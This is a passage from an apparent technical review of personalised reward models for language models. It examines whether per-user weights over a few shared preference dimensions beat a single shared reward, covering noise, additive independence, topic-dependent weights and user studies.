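On PRISM, the shared reward predicted 63.3% of choices, compared with 59.0% for the original reward model. On both datasets, a reward fitted to one person predicted that person's choices about as well as a reward fitted to someone else chosen at random.

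A method that could never detect individual preferences would give the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues also ran tests on data to which they had added such preferences. In one test, simulated users had different likes and dislikes, and at least two users disagreed on 37% of the pairs. In another, they altered the PRISM embeddings so that two groups of users had opposite preferences about one quality.

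| Data | One reward for everyone | A reward for each user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated users | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM with a planted preference | 57% | 88% |
| PRISM with nothing planted | 57% | 54% |

The method can therefore find individual preferences in datasets of this size, at least when the preferences are strong. The planted preference in PRISM was half as large as the typical difference between two responses' embeddings, and real preferences may be much weaker. The method also matched only about half of the simulated users to their own reward, so good predictions don't guarantee that the weights are right.

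The embedding is another limit, because it comes from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and that training does little to make the model keep information about qualities people disagree about. Eldagla and colleagues accept that individual preferences may exist in a form their method can't recover. Their result removes some of the best evidence that a few learned dimensions capture differences between users, but it doesn't show that users want the same thing.

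### Disagreement and noise

The shared reward fails to predict about a third of choices. Some of these failures may reflect real differences between users, but people also choose inconsistently. If Ann and Ben each pick the shorter of two answers 70% of the time, they disagree in 42% of comparisons even though their preferences are identical.

Asking each person the same question twice would separate the two causes. If Ann picks an answer with probability p and Ben picks it with probability q, then

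average agreement with oneself − agreement with each other = (p − q)²

If Ann and Ben each have a 70% probability of choosing the first of two responses, each gives the same answer twice 58% of the time and agrees with the other person 58% of the time, so the difference is zero. If Ann's probability is 90% and Ben's is 50%, they give the same answer twice 66% of the time on average but agree with each other 50% of the time. The 16-point difference is real disagreement. The question has to be repeated late enough that people don't just remember their first answer.

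PRISM can't support this calculation, because different participants hardly ever judged the same responses. Researchers have to estimate the differences with a model, and the estimates are rough because each person made only a handful of choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for giving each user a single fixed set of weights with no measure of uncertainty. A range for each weight would at least show whether two users differ by more than chance.

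Whatever the data eventually show, some wishes will fall outside any short list of dimensions, such as the student's wish for blunt comments on an argument but gentle ones on spelling. Letting users put such wishes in the prompt is a sensible design, but it gives up the first premise, that a few dimensions capture what users want.

### Brevity that counts only if the answer is correct

Suppose a user likes short answers but has no use for a wrong answer of any length:

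| | Short | Long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one model gives short correct answers half the time and long wrong ones otherwise, while a second gives long correct answers half the time and short wrong ones otherwise. Both are correct half the time and short half the time, so they have the same average scores for correctness and brevity, and the same weighted total whatever the weights. But the first model is worth 5 to this user and the second is worth 3.

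This user violates a condition that Keeney and Raiffa call additive independence in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The condition holds when a person comparing gambles cares only about the chances of each level on each attribute, not about which levels occur together. Without it, no sum of separate values for correctness and brevity can represent the person's preferences between gambles. A weighted sum also requires each extra point on a score to be worth the same as the last, but rescaling the scores can fix that.

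A developer can fix this example by adding an objective for answers that are both correct and short. If c is 1 for a correct answer, b is 1 for a short one, and each is 0 otherwise, the values in the table equal 6c + 4cb. A weighted sum with 60% on "correct" and 40% on "correct and short" therefore fits this user exactly. But five qualities form ten pairs and ten qualities form 45, so a list of objectives that covers every pair is no longer short. Making correctness a constraint is simpler. The problem is also smaller on easy questions, where a good model's answers are nearly all correct, because among correct answers this user's preference for brevity behaves like an ordinary weight. A weighted sum of correctness and brevity alone is least reliable on hard questions, where the model is often wrong.

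Considering only a few attributes is also different from adding up their weighted scores. Liao and colleagues support their assumption of short attribute lists partly with "take-the-best", a decision rule from psychology in which a person compares options on the most important attribute and looks at the next one only if there is a tie. For three yes-or-no attributes, weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 reproduce this rule, because each weight is larger than all the later ones together. No weights reproduce it when scores are finely graded, because even a tiny lead on the first attribute has to outweigh any lead on the others.

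### Jokes in chat but not in medical advice

Suppose a user puts 40% of the weight on humour when chatting and none when asking about chest pain. A single setting of 20% for both could make the chat dull and still produce a joke in the answer about chest pain.

Vodrahalli and colleagues found that the inferred reasons for people's choices vary a lot with the topic. Accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness dominated for questions about computer science and AI. Humour and engagement hardly ever appeared for those questions, but were much more common for the arts and humanities. This is weak evidence that weights change with the topic, because different people asked the questions and the available answers limit what the reasons can be. If neither of two programming answers contains a joke, humour can't be the reason for choosing one of them, however much the user likes it.

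The Preference Orchestrator's gain over equal weights is better evidence, but it concerns a typical user, and equal weights are a weak baseline. A stricter test would compare the Orchestrator with the best single set of weights for each person.

There are two ways to repair the third premise. One is to learn separate weights for each topic, but this requires many more weights. If there are five qualities and their weights sum to one, a user has four free weights, which becomes 84 with a separate set for each of the 21 topics in the Chatbot Arena study.

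The alternative is to build the context into the score. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to score "appropriate humour" and rate a joke about chest pain as unfunny. The user's weight can then stay at 40% for every prompt. This works well if people agree on where jokes belong. If a nurse enjoys jokes about hospitals and a patient doesn't, the same response needs a different score for each, which violates the fourth premise.

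### One name for several qualities

Annotators agreed only modestly about verbosity in the first round of ratings for *HelpSteer2*, perhaps partly because a word such as "concise" covers several things. Vodrahalli and colleagues, for example, count both a preference for one-line code and a preference for simple language as conciseness. Simple language often takes more words, so a user who wants plain explanations and a user who wants short ones could both turn up "conciseness" but need opposite changes.

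A scorer's measure of a quality can also depend on which model wrote the example texts. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models identical instructions to write pairs of texts that differed in one quality, such as repetition or fluency. They then used each model's texts to find the direction in the embedding that corresponded to that quality. The two models' directions nearly coincided for creativity and formatting but were partly opposed for repetition, with a cosine similarity of −0.25. Both sets of texts looked correct when the researchers read them. A developer who trained a reward model on one set might therefore get quite a different control from a developer who used the other.

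When users mean different things by the same quality, the developer can split it. If some mean word count and others mean simple language, the developer can score both and let each user weight the one they care about. Each score then means the same thing to everybody, but the list is longer and users have to understand how its entries differ.

### How different users have to be

Learning shared dimensions from choices requires users who differ. Suppose everyone gives detail and brevity equal weight. An answer that scores 8 for detail and 2 for brevity then has the same total as one that scores 2 and 8, so a model that has swapped the two scores predicts these users' choices as well as a correct model would. But it would pick the brief answer for a new user who puts 80% of the weight on detail. Choices by people with unequal weights would have revealed the mistake.

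*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves a theorem based on this idea. If users' weights together span every direction in the space of shared scores that could change which response is best for some user, a system that simply acts on its current best estimate has a bounded total loss, however long people use it. Otherwise, the total loss grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions. The spanning condition holds whenever no combination of dimensions leaves every user indifferent. The theorem assumes a fixed set of users with constant weights, choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to more than two options, and a clear best response for each user and prompt.

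Kang describes this diversity as both necessary and sufficient, but its necessity is doubtful. The paper's companion result for stored comparisons reaches the same fast learning without assuming diversity. The likely reason is that the theorems measure only losses to existing users. If a dimension makes no difference to any of these users, a mistake about it doesn't affect them, and if it does make a difference, their choices will reveal it. The other assumptions therefore seem to guarantee the diversity condition already. Diversity matters for newcomers, as in the example, but the theorems don't cover them. The evidence is also limited to simulations. The condition holds in the main simulation, which has ten users and ten dimensions, and the paper reports no case where it fails.

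Users' choices don't show which dimensions a developer should name, even when the users are diverse. Weights of 0.8 on detail and 0.2 on brevity give a response the same total score as weights of 0.5 on the sum of the two and 0.3 on detail minus brevity. If negative weights are allowed, both pairs of dimensions fit every user's choices equally well.

On the Community Alignment dataset, the rewards that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to individual users were nearly the same as the shared reward. At least with their method, the dataset does not appear diverse enough to identify several dimensions, even though its participants come from five countries.

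### Tests with real users

Developers usually test a steerable policy by choosing the weights themselves and scoring the result with reward models. Bose and colleagues point out one reason: a stored dataset records what people thought of old responses, but those people are no longer available to judge new ones. Simulated users are a poor substitute here because researchers often create them by drawing random weights on known rewards, and such users satisfy all four premises by construction.

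Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The system learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 comparisons. In the other 15, the volunteers chose between GPT-4o's ordinary answer and a version adapted to their weights, without knowing that the purpose of the comparisons had changed. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The dimensions came from the simulated users with seven pairs of traits, so a few hand-picked qualities were enough to produce answers that real people liked better.

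It is less clear that the individual weights were responsible. If most volunteers liked longer answers, for example, a single adjustment for everybody might have won just as often. The study did not compare a person's own weights with the group's average or with another volunteer's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, that comparison showed no benefit from using a person's own weights.

The same paper compares learned weights with written preferences. PRISM participants wrote descriptions of what they wanted, and answers generated from these descriptions beat ordinary answers 61.9% of the time. Answers based on weights learned from ten choices won 80.2% of the time. But language models imitating the participants made those choices, so the weights were fitted to the imitations rather than to the people who wrote the descriptions. A language model also judged the answers.

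A more convincing study would let people set or reveal their weights, then show them answers produced with their own weights, the average weights and another participant's weights. The answers would cover several topics and appear in random order. Repeating some comparisons would measure how consistent each person is. If people prefer answers made with their own weights 55% of the time, researchers would need about 780 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference, whereas the 28 volunteers made 420.
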